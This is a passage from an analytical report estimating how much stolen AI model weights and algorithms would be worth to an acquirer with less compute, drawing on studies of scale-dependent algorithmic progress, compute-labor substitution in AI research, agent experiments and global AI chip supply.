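The curves for the two Transformers had nearly the same slope, so the newer components help by about the same factor at every size tested. The LSTM's curve was flatter. To match a Transformer trained with about 10^15 operations (single arithmetic steps), the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. To match a better-performing Transformer, it needed 29 times as much. If the lines stay straight, it would need about 77 times as much at the compute levels of 2017.

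Another change is in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most extra compute into bigger models. Two years later, DeepMind found that the model and the text should grow in equal proportion. Researchers call this the Chinchilla rule, after the model DeepMind trained with it. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the difference between the two rules from published formulas.

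Extended to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for 2023, the results are as follows.

| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale | Does the gain grow with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | Yes |
| Chinchilla rule for dividing compute | 3.7-fold | Yes |
| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold | Treated as constant |
| Together | about 3,360-fold | |

The two changes whose gains grow with scale make up 88% of the total when measured in logarithms, which turn multiplied gains into sums. The reconstruction still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Gundlach and colleagues think this gap could come from better data, errors in their extrapolation or many small innovations they didn't test.

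The gains are smaller in small training runs. The changes they tested, including the move to Transformers, together gave less than a tenfold gain at the smallest scale, and other work on data and architecture would raise that to about 76-fold at most. They say algorithmic progress at 10^16 operations may have been only about 20-fold over a decade, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware over the same time.

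So growing compute seems to explain much of what looked like algorithmic progress. The compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year. If a laboratory had trained the same kind of modern Transformer every year, with compute growing at this pace and no new ideas, its measured algorithmic efficiency would have risen by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but not at all relative to an ordinary Transformer.

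### How far the extrapolation holds

An H100 running at full speed could finish the largest training runs in this study in about an hour. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs in the original version stopped below 10^17 operations, so the figures for 2023 extrapolate the lines by about five orders of magnitude. Small errors in the slopes therefore have a large effect. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two slopes by 25% in each direction, keeping the measured error at 10^16 operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain in every variant.

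Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that their comparison may have put the LSTM at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years finding good training settings for large Transformers and hardly any time doing so for large LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. The experiments left out mixtures of experts (networks that use only some of their parts for each token), improvements in data, and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful answers). For mixtures of experts, the paper uses a published estimate of a twofold gain at any scale.

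That estimate may be too low. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, two later studies found gains of sevenfold at 10^22 operations and 20-fold at 10^20. These estimates differ widely, but both studies found that the gain keeps growing with compute.

Epoch AI observes that capabilities improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. That is hard to explain if the improvements came from methods that need ever-larger training runs.

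Cunningham and colleagues think Gundlach's group has shown conclusively that a scale-free measure of efficiency is wrong. That is fair for Transformers and LSTMs, where the gap widened within the range tested, but too strong for the claim that nearly nine-tenths of past progress depended on scale, which rests on extrapolation beyond that range.

### What a stolen method is worth to a smaller laboratory

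A stolen algorithmic secret can be much more useful to a thief with more compute. Suppose DeepMind had kept the Chinchilla rule secret and a rival had stolen it. By the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, a rival training with 10^20 operations would have needed about 1.2 times as much compute without the rule. At 10^22 operations, it would have needed roughly 3 times as much, and at 10^24, about 18 times as much.

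The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM follows a similar pattern. The fitted curves imply that it grows with roughly the cube root of training compute, so a thousand times as much compute makes the advantage ten times as large. The table shows what a new method that behaves like this would be worth to an acquirer that stole it, if the method made training ten times as efficient at the original developer's scale.

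| Acquirer's training compute, relative to the developer's | Gain in efficiency from the stolen method |
|---|---|
| Equal | 10-fold |
| One-fifth | 5.8-fold |
| One-tenth | 4.6-fold |
| One-hundredth | 2.2-fold |
| One-thousandth | None |

The gain then rises as the acquirer's compute grows, by 44% a year if that compute triples annually and by 14% a year if it grows only 1.5-fold. An acquirer that starts with a hundredth of the developer's compute would reach the full tenfold gain after about four years at the faster rate and more than eleven at the slower. By then, a better method would probably have replaced the stolen one.

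A stolen method that works equally well at any scale helps immediately and then loses value, while one that works better at larger scale may be worth little at first and more later. The value of the second kind depends on the acquirer's supply of chips.

Cunningham and colleagues take this idea to its limit in an appendix. In their extreme model,

capability = min(A, T) × T

where *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *T* is training compute, and min(A, T) is whichever of the two is smaller. Better algorithms help only as long as *A* is below *T*. Past that point, more of *A* does nothing until *T* catches up.

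Suppose the developer has *A* = 10 and *T* = 10, so its model has a capability of 100. The acquirer has *T* = 1 and steals both the weights and the algorithms. The stolen model still has a capability of 100, because the developer has already trained it. But if the acquirer uses the stolen algorithms to train a new model from scratch, that model's capability is min(10, 1) × 1 = 1, the same as with algorithms of quality 1. If efficiency multiplied compute in the usual way, its capability would be 10.

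The acquirer needs ten times its original compute to train a model as good as the stolen one. That takes 2.1 years if its compute triples every year and 5.7 years if it grows 1.5-fold. It would have taken the same time without the theft, provided the acquirer's own algorithms kept pace with its compute. The stolen algorithms therefore save it the research but don't let it train such a model sooner. In the proportional model with the same starting values, however, they would shorten the 5.7-year wait to 4.6 years.

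The extreme model also rules out runaway progress on fixed compute. An AI researcher that raised *A* from 10 to 1,000 would leave the acquirer's next model at 1 and the developer's at 100. If something close to this model holds, the acquirer's automated researchers could keep improving its methods, but it would gain almost nothing from the improvements until it got more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues present the model as an illustration and have not fitted it to data. It also describes only training from scratch, while an acquirer would probably continue training the stolen weights. This difference could matter a great deal for reinforcement learning. Forethought reports suggestive evidence that reinforcement learning works poorly on small models because they succeed too rarely to learn much from the rewards, though nobody has measured the effect cleanly. An acquirer unable to train a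 large model could apply reinforcement learning to a stolen one, and might gain much more than by applying it to any model it had trained itself.

### Whether research could turn to smaller scales

The historical pattern may reflect what researchers wanted more than what is possible. Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers expected ever-larger budgets, so they had good reason to look for methods that work well in large runs. If they had expected a fixed budget, they might have looked for methods that get more out of small runs, as university laboratories with few chips already do to some extent. An acquirer cut off from new chips would have the same incentive.

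At least one method seems to work better in small training runs. Forethought cites a paper which finds that filtering out poor text helps when training compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. An acquirer with few chips might therefore gain from filtering, though a developer with abundant chips would have little use for it. The acquirer could also test small-scale methods at full size, since its own training runs are small.

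There is mixed evidence on how much compute past discoveries required. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed to use more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or more than eight H100s at a time. But the compute requirements of the more demanding innovations have doubled every year. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reports that the largest advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate, and sees this as an obstacle to a software intelligence explosion.

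Both findings can be true, because Barnett counted innovations and the Chicago team looked at the biggest ones. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, most changes since 2017 gave small gains, while a single architecture change accounted for 72% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. An acquirer with a few thousand chips could probably find many small improvements but might miss the rare large ones.

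Even so, some algorithmic improvements show up in small experiments. A Transformer already beats an LSTM by a factor of about eight in a run that one modern chip could do in seconds, although it took a large cluster to get the full benefit. The Chinchilla rule would have been harder to find this way. Below about 10^20 operations, the two ways of dividing compute perform almost equally well, so a laboratory restricted to runs of that size would have had little reason to suspect that its existing rule was wrong.

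Forethought also concludes that the evidence on fixed compute could point in either direction. Using figures from the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, it calculates that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months, instead of every seven, if training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations. Almost all of the remaining gain would have come from the Transformer. Taken alone, this suggests slower progress on a fixed stock of chips. But if each scale of compute opens up its own set of methods, past progress is a poor guide to how many remain to be found at scales that developers have only just reached. Automated researchers might find many or very few.

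A thief could have an advantage here over the small laboratories of the past. Even 100,000 H100s provide far more compute than the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule needed to first show gains, so a thief with that many chips can already use every well-known method. But it could not use future methods that work only in runs larger than its chips can support.

### Better data as a source of progress

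Some of what researchers have called algorithmic progress may come from better training data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that models have improved largely because developers now train them on better text. Early models learned from raw web pages. Recent ones learn from heavily filtered text and from large amounts of mathematics, code and test questions that other models have written, all chosen to improve the skills that people measure. Epoch AI adds that developers spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions.

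Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published training recipe and a published text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two, with up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Over the six years, better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The newest recipe and text together made it 15 times as efficient, or about 1.57 times a year, which is much less than the two gains multiplied.

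The result for recipes agrees with that of Gundlach and colleagues, who also found that changes since 2017 add little in small runs. Patel and Han don't conclude that work on models was unimportant, because many of the changes made larger training runs possible by keeping training stable or reducing the memory it needs, which a small experiment can't show. They also suspect that better text helps large models less, because these have room to learn from poor text as well as good. They did not test text written by models, or reinforcement learning, which they credit with much of the progress of the last two years.

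Patel and Han's result favors a slow-growing acquirer more than the experiments on architecture do. They held compute fixed, and efficiency still rose 1.57-fold a year. If that pace continued, an acquirer that never added a chip would keep improving, at least while better text kept appearing. If its compute also grew 1.5-fold a year, its effective compute would grow about 2.4-fold a year. If good text helps small models most, an acquirer with few chips might gain more from it than the developer does.

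However, most of the collections tested were selected from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how well developers can filter a fixed archive. Patel and Han treat text written by models as the main way past this limit, but say they don't know how well it works.

A thief with only the weights would lack the developer's training data but could use the stolen model to generate new data. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's ability and took about 3% of the compute. The example is old and the task was narrow, but this kind of copying has since become routine. If progress comes mainly from data, the stolen model is worth more to the thief as a source of training text than it would be under the extreme model of scale-bound algorithms.

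The data view also bears on what automated researchers could do. Patel and Han cite AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many improvements in training text are easy to test by training on different versions and comparing the results. A stolen model could run such tests for the acquirer at whatever scale the acquirer trains.

### How fast followers catch up

The compute needed to match an existing model has been falling much faster than threefold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI, estimates this fall for models from 2023 to 2025. It uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and an index of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, it tracks the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The required compute fell 16-fold a year at the median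 level and about 60-fold in a weighted average. After considering other evidence, MIRI expects a fall of about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% range from twofold to 200-fold.

The yearly fall in the compute needed varies widely between ability levels, from twofold to 30,000-fold. In the comments on the full post, a reader objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 had used a great deal of compute for their ability, which made their successors look unusually efficient. Excluding both models left the median at 16-fold and lowered the average to 44-fold, and the reader withdrew the objection.

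Developers may also have tuned later models to do well on benchmarks. Some later models use much more compute for each answer, which lets them reach a given score with less training. An acquirer short of chips would need that extra compute every time it used the model. The reader still agreed that threefold is too low, and forecast a fall of about 13-fold over the following year for one level of the index.

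Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) also found faster progress than earlier work did, though they call their estimates broadly consistent with it. Their paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measures progress on a single scale that combines 38 benchmarks.

Catching up is easier than leading because a follower already knows the result is possible and can learn from the leader. The rate at which followers catch up is therefore weak evidence of how fast a leader could advance on fixed compute, and MIRI distinguishes the two.

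The difference in rates greatly affects how long stolen weights stay useful. Suppose the stolen model took 100 times as much compute to train as the acquirer could use for a training run. The table gives the time until the acquirer could train an equally good model itself, if each rate applied to the acquirer.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Source of the rate | If the acquirer's compute stays constant | If it grows 1.5-fold a year |
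|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold | Patel and Han, small runs | 10.2 years | 5.4 years |
| 3-fold | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 4.2 years | 3.1 years |
| 20-fold | MIRI's expectation | 1.5 years | 1.4 years |

At the slowest rate of algorithmic progress, adding chips halves the time until stolen weights lose their advantage, and the weights stay valuable for many years to an actor that can't add chips. At MIRI's rate, they lose their advantage within about a year and a half, whether or not the acquirer's compute grows.

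Followers that catch up quickly still depend partly on compute growth at the leading developers, because they copy the leaders' methods and train on their models' output. If the leaders stopped scaling, followers would close the remaining gap and then have less to copy. Stealing an unreleased model lets the acquirer start copying months early, but to surpass that model it would need advances that no one has made yet.

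## Can automated researchers make up for scarce experimental compute?

Advances require researchers to think of ideas and experiments to test them. A stolen model that can do research gives the acquirer more researchers, but the acquirer still has to run experiments on its own chips. If clever researchers can learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments, the model could speed up the acquirer's research a great deal. Otherwise, most of the new ideas would go untested until chips became available.

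### How much extra labor is worth

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If compute gets 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimizes its costs will increase its compute per researcher by σ percent. Compute and labor are substitutes if σ is above one and complements if it is below one, in which case the scarcer input limits output.

The usual formula treats σ as constant:

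R = [wK^ρ + (1 − w)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here *R* is research output, *K* is experimental compute, *L* is research labor (people and AI together) and *w* is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^w × L^(1−w), which Whitfill and colleagues used when they added human researchers to their model.

Suppose *K* and *L* are both 1 now, with equal weights, and *L* rises to 1,000 while *K* stays the same. At an elasticity of 0.7, ρ is about −0.43, so L^ρ falls to 0.05. The average of 1 and 0.05 is 0.526, and raising that to the power 1/ρ gives 4.5, so a thousand times the labor produces only 4.5 times the research. The table repeats the calculation for other elasticities.

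| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with 10 times the labor | With 1,000 times the labor | With unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |

The elasticity matters little for a modest increase in labor, since ten times the labor gives between about two and four times the research. For a thousandfold increase, the amount of research varies by a factor of more than 100 depending on the elasticity.

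The result also depends on how much weight the model gives each input. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimizes its costs, an input's weight equals its share of research spending, and they cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. With a weight of one-third on labor, the thousandfold increase would yield 2.4 times the research at an elasticity of 0.7 and 10 times at an elasticity of 1. With two-thirds on labor, as Whitfill and colleagues assumed for OpenAI, it would yield 10 times the research at an elasticity of 0.7 and 100 times at an elasticity of 1.

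### Two estimates from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the only direct attempt to measure σ for AI research, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected figures on staff, wages, compute and compute prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, giving 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They looked at how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

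Their first version uses total research compute and gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between compute and staff, which in the formula makes them strong substitutes. Compute became far cheaper relative to staff over the decade, and the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it. If the two were complements, that share should have shrunk.

The second version counts experiments close in size to a company's largest training run. If research compute and the largest run both grow tenfold, the company can run only as many of these experiments as before, whereas its experimental compute rises tenfold in the first version. Whitfill and Wu also account for companies learning from smaller runs. If a company can predict full-scale results from runs a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. This multiplier doesn't affect their estimate as long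 as it stays constant.

Training runs grew faster than compute prices fell, so each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to staff. The companies kept paying for these experiments, and the estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra researchers would produce nothing without extra near-frontier experiments.

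The estimates differ depending on whether useful experiments have to grow with the models. The gap is too large to be ordinary statistical noise because, allowing for uncertainty in the data, the first estimate has a 95% range of roughly 1.3 to 3.9 and the second has an upper limit of about 0.7. The data are still too weak to settle which version is right.

The main problem is that Whitfill and Wu couldn't observe research compute. They assumed that it was one-third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As they point out, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so the second estimate could be badly wrong. Mathematically, that estimate reflects only how staff numbers moved with relative prices once training compute is held fixed, and it contains no independent information about experiments.

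The one-third figure is also hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's breakdown, which attributed only about a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 R&D compute spending to final runs. Epoch AI counted only the run that produced each released version as final, and excluded the "derisking runs" that prepare for it. By that definition, the ratio of other research compute to final training compute was about nine to one. A ratio that was wrong by the same factor every year would not distort the two estimates, because the calculation absorbs constant factors, but a ratio that changed over time would distort both.

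The other inputs are also rough. The headcounts include staff who do no research, many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each company was using. They got similar results in every variation they tried, including different ways of calculating wages and research compute.

Whitfill and Wu think the data for the first version are better. But they also say that including training compute in the calculation should not have changed the first version's answer if that version were correct, and it did. The answer was likely to change whichever version was right, though, because they built their research compute figures from training compute, so holding training compute fixed removes all the variation in research compute.

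### The argument from manufacturing

A 2014 study estimated the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. Epoch AI's researchers argued that if AI research is similar, a software-only explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. In response, Davidson calculates in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that an elasticity of 0.7 would limit AI progress to about six times its present speed, however many researchers a company had and however good they were. (The table gives five because he rounds the elasticity slightly upwards.) He adds that economists' estimates for other fields run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the limit between two and 100 times the present speed.

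Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher elasticity in AI research. The manufacturing studies cover changes of only about twofold in the ratio of labor to capital, so they are a poor guide to a thousandfold increase. Longer-run studies also tend to find higher elasticities, perhaps because companies need time to find ways of working that suit a new mix of inputs. He thinks millions of fast AI researchers could reorganize their work in days or weeks.

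The factory estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey Davidson mentions, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee. The median guess was six times. That is above the limit of five for an elasticity of 0.7 with equal weights, so anyone who believes the guess has to reject the manufacturing figure, at least for improvements in researcher quality. The survey is weak evidence, though, because it covered only eight people.

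He also thinks a limit below ten times the present speed is implausible, and he doubts one below 30 times. AI researchers could save compute by stopping experiments early, for example, and most such savings have no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. These judgments lead him to an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. That range mainly reflects his view of the maximum speed, because his other arguments are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing estimate but don't point to a particular number. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year, on fixed hardware, at 10% to 40%.

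The history of AI also counts against a low elasticity, at least for raw compute. Training compute rose about ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2023. Suppose experimental compute rose as much and research labor rose a thousandfold. If the two inputs had mattered equally in 2012 and the elasticity were 0.7, doubling compute in 2023 would have raised research output by only about 1%, because compute would have become so abundant relative to labor. Companies would hardly spend billions on compute for so small a gain. If the inputs mattered equally in 2023 instead, extra researchers would have added almost nothing in 2012.

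The near-frontier version of the argument avoids this problem, since the number of near-frontier experiments has not grown nearly that much. Davidson replies that this number has shrunk worldwide, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, yet progress did not slow. This is a fair point about the industry as a whole. But a company that spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million can still run as many experiments, each a thousandth the size of its training run, if its research budget has grown in proportion. The number per company may therefore have held steady while the number of researchers grew.

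### When experiments get cheaper

The elasticity describes how much research a given mix of labor and compute produces at one moment. It doesn't cover the effect of better software on both inputs over time. To include that effect, the formula *R* can be put inside the equation for progress, with the chip stock held constant:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × R(A^ε K, A^η L)^λ

As before, η is the percentage by which the work of automated researchers rises when algorithmic efficiency, *A*, rises by 1%. The new exponent, ε, is the percentage by which the number of experiments the chips can run rises for the same 1% increase. If ε is zero and the elasticity is below one, experiments eventually limit research however many researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu assume that ε is zero, so in their model an elasticity below one rules out an explosion unless ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve, which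 they consider implausible.

If ε is above zero, both inputs grow even though the chip stock doesn't. When the elasticity of substitution is below one, the slower-growing input determines the pace of progress, and the earlier condition for runaway progress applies to that input. Runaway progress is then possible even if the inputs are perfect complements, provided that the compute needed per experiment falls fast enough.

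Davidson considers this a decisive objection to treating compute as a fixed input. Whether he is right depends on how much compute the experiments need. As methods improve, testing ideas on a model as capable as last year's takes less compute. But if a test must use a fixed fraction of the compute for the next big run, better methods don't help, because they get more out of both runs and the ratio stays the same. An acquirer with a fixed chip stock could then run more tests only by making its big runs smaller or by taking chips from other uses.

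### What the laboratories' own figures add

The split of OpenAI's research compute indicates how much the company values experiments and other exploratory work, but not how easily researchers could replace them. A company could spend nine-tenths of its R&D compute on exploration whether compute and research labor were strong complements or strong substitutes. It would be more informative to see how that share changes once AI makes research labor much cheaper. OpenAI's total R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, but that total doesn't separate experiments from automated researchers.

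The newest figures have the same problem. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic is evidently still short of chips even though it uses AI heavily in its own research. But much of this capacity serves customers, and Anthropic would also need chips to run its AI researchers, so the spending fits a high elasticity as well as a low one.

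To get better evidence, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers could randomly vary how much research labor and experimental compute each team gets, or run the same experiment more cheaply with AI labor instead of people. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. Developers have not published results from any such experiment or survey. Ho and Whitfill likewise argue that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realize, and that experiments would be the best way to improve it.

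### Agents on a small training task

METR (2026) ran a test closer to actual research, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100s. Contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two between May 2024 and April 2026. Based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each record, METR concluded that a 1% speedup takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

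METR then had six AI models try to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 each for chips and for running the model. For each model, it calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent's gain equals what a person would achieve with the same money. Agents achieve more than people below this budget and less above it.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest. Opus 4.8 finished with a speedup of about 1.5%. It must already have gained about 1.3% by its $3,300 horizon, so the remaining $6,700 added only about 0.2 percentage points. A person working at METR's estimated rate would have gained about 4% with the full $10,000.

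These horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. If a 1% speedup cost a person $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120, and at $10,000 it would be $14,400. The diminishing returns don't depend on that estimate. METR notes that the newer models kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, but each gain took far more money than the last.

METR thinks that cheaper experiments would probably not have raised the final speedup, even though experiments took up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. It attributes that high share mostly to its own setup, which gave each agent constant access to 32 GPUs. The human contributors did better with much less compute, and one of them told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." They worked mostly on a single GPU, and each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on compute for all their records combined.

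The agents seem to have had few good ideas. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them small changes to the same few settings. The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of the two best agents' ideas, but considered most of them minor adjustments that would be less useful for other models.

For a task this small, good judgment can evidently replace a lot of compute, so a stolen model with better judgment could be worth much more than these agents. But a training run in the contest takes under two minutes, and METR notes that finding out how well a new training method works on a leading model may require millions of dollars of compute. So the study doesn't show whether judgment can replace experiments at that scale.

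The test is also somewhat out of date. The Decoder notes that stronger models have appeared since, including Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on a test of solving unfamiliar puzzles, compared with 1.5% for Opus 4.8. It also objects that METR tested agents working on their own, when people usually work with them. METR acknowledges this, and another of its analyses suggests that people and agents are more productive together. After Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI, Thomas Kwa of METR argued that coding agents alone had probably more than doubled individual researchers' productivity.

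### Researchers and experiments share the same chips

The table at the start of this section assumes that extra labor is free, but an acquirer has to run its automated researchers on chips that it could otherwise use for experiments. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, provides a rough guide to the cost. Using METR's data, it found that time horizons grew almost as fast when it capped spending on the AI for each task at 1/32 of what a person would cost. For a person paid $150 an hour, the cap comes to about $4.70 per hour of human work, which buys a little over two hours on an H100 at $2 an hour.

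At that rate, an acquirer with 50,000 H100s and 1,000 human researchers could get about 100 times its staff's work from the stolen model by running it on every chip around the clock, but it would then have no chips left for experiments. Suppose it previously used all its chips for experiments, labor and compute had equal weight, and the model is as good as the staff at every part of research. The table shows the split of chips between the model and experiments that gives the most research, and how much research output rises after the theft. It also shows the results of the same formula for an acquirer with the same staff but only 5,000 chips.

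| Elasticity | 50,000 chips: share running researchers | Research output, relative to before the theft | 5,000 chips: share running researchers | Research output, relative to before the theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 1.7 times | 0% | No change |
| 0.7 | 19% | 2.4 times | 12% | 1.1 times |
| 0.83 | 31% | 3.3 times | 25% | 1.3 times |
| 1 | 50% | 5 times | 45% | 1.7 times |
| 2 | 99% | 26 times | 99% | 6.4 times |

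With fewer chips, the smaller acquirer can run only a tenth as many automated researchers, and each adds less because the acquirer's human staff already had too few experiments to work with. At an elasticity of 0.5, it does best not to use the stolen model for research at all. The figures probably overstate how much automated researchers would help either acquirer, because Redwood Research's cost comes from self-contained tasks and no current model can do every part of research as well as people.

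If AI does nearly all the research in both laboratories, a developer running the same model on ten times the acquirer's chips can run ten times as many automated researchers and ten times as many experiments. It therefore gets ten times the research output at any elasticity. A high elasticity makes the theft more valuable to the acquirer but does not narrow this gap.

Stealing the developer's methods, such as its training code, along with the weights would ease the shortage of experimental compute if the methods reduce the compute each experiment needs at the acquirer's scale. Suppose they let an acquirer with 5,000 chips run twice as many experiments per chip. At an elasticity of 0.7, the methods alone would multiply its research output by 1.6, the weights alone by 1.1, and both together by 1.9. At an elasticity of 1, the weights alone would multiply output by 1.7 and the methods alone by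 1.4. An acquirer with few chips might therefore gain more from the methods than from the weights if experiments are hard to replace.

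## How fast can an acquirer's compute grow?

Most of the estimates so far depend on how fast the acquirer's compute grows, and the examples used rates from 1.5-fold to fourfold a year. How fast a real acquirer can grow its compute depends on its supply of chips, money and electricity.

### The world's stock of AI chips

Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of AI chips from all the major designers has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The pace seems to be falling. According to Epoch AI's newer figures, the capacity sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 was new, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

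If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total stock will eventually fall to that rate. The stock tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so buyers added about 13 million that year. Adding 2.5 times as many in 2026 would bring the stock to about 53 million, 2.7 times its level a year earlier.

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of this capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about a quarter. All except Meta rent some of their chips to other companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

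A single developer's compute can grow faster than the world's for a while if the developer takes a larger share of the chips. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, and it used the equivalent of 8.5% of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. If that growth continued while the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, OpenAI would need every AI chip in the world after about five years. Leading developers' compute growth will have to slow well before then.

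Shortages of memory and electricity could slow the whole industry. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor. HBM is so scarce that even Nvidia, its largest buyer, plans to put less of it in next year's best chip. Electricity supply also limits growth. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power in a single data center doubles every 10 months, while the record for computing capacity doubles every seven. Power therefore grows 2.3-fold a year and computing capacity 3.3-fold, so better chips account for only about 1.4-fold. An actor that couldn't get more electricity could grow only about 1.4-fold a year, and only by replacing its old chips.

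Money seems to be a less urgent limit. Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's finances that funding was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, although the five big companies' investment was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Money will matter before long, because investment in computing infrastructure has doubled from 0.7% to 1.4% of American GDP, and four more doublings would take it to 22%. Cunningham and colleagues also name power, capital and economic growth as possible limits on compute.

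### How much compute China has

Most writing on weight theft focuses on China as the acquirer, and estimates of China's compute seem to conflict. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put Chinese companies' share of world AI compute at just over 5% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026) reported an estimate, based on customs records, that about 10% of the compute sold since 2022 had ended up in China, counting chips made there, and 72% in the United States.

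Smuggling explains most of the difference. The 5% figure leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the compute in China. Adding these chips raises the 5% figure to more than 8%. One estimate also counts chips by owner, while the other counts them by location. Neither includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

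If 660,000 is a third of the total, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, only slightly more than the 1.7 million that OpenAI alone used. The total could be higher, because information about Chinese data centers is poor. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures in another Epoch AI dataset as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems.

### What China can make

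Huawei is China's largest designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Its newest Ascend chip performs about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. The 1.5 million chips will have about as much computing power as 880,000 H100s, or less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia will ship this year.

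Memory is the tightest limit. The table breaks down Huawei's 2026 output by the memory in each chip, using Epoch AI's estimates of chip numbers and an approximate conversion to H100-equivalents.

| Type of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 | 43% |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 510,000 | 380,000 | 43% |
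| Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 | 14% |

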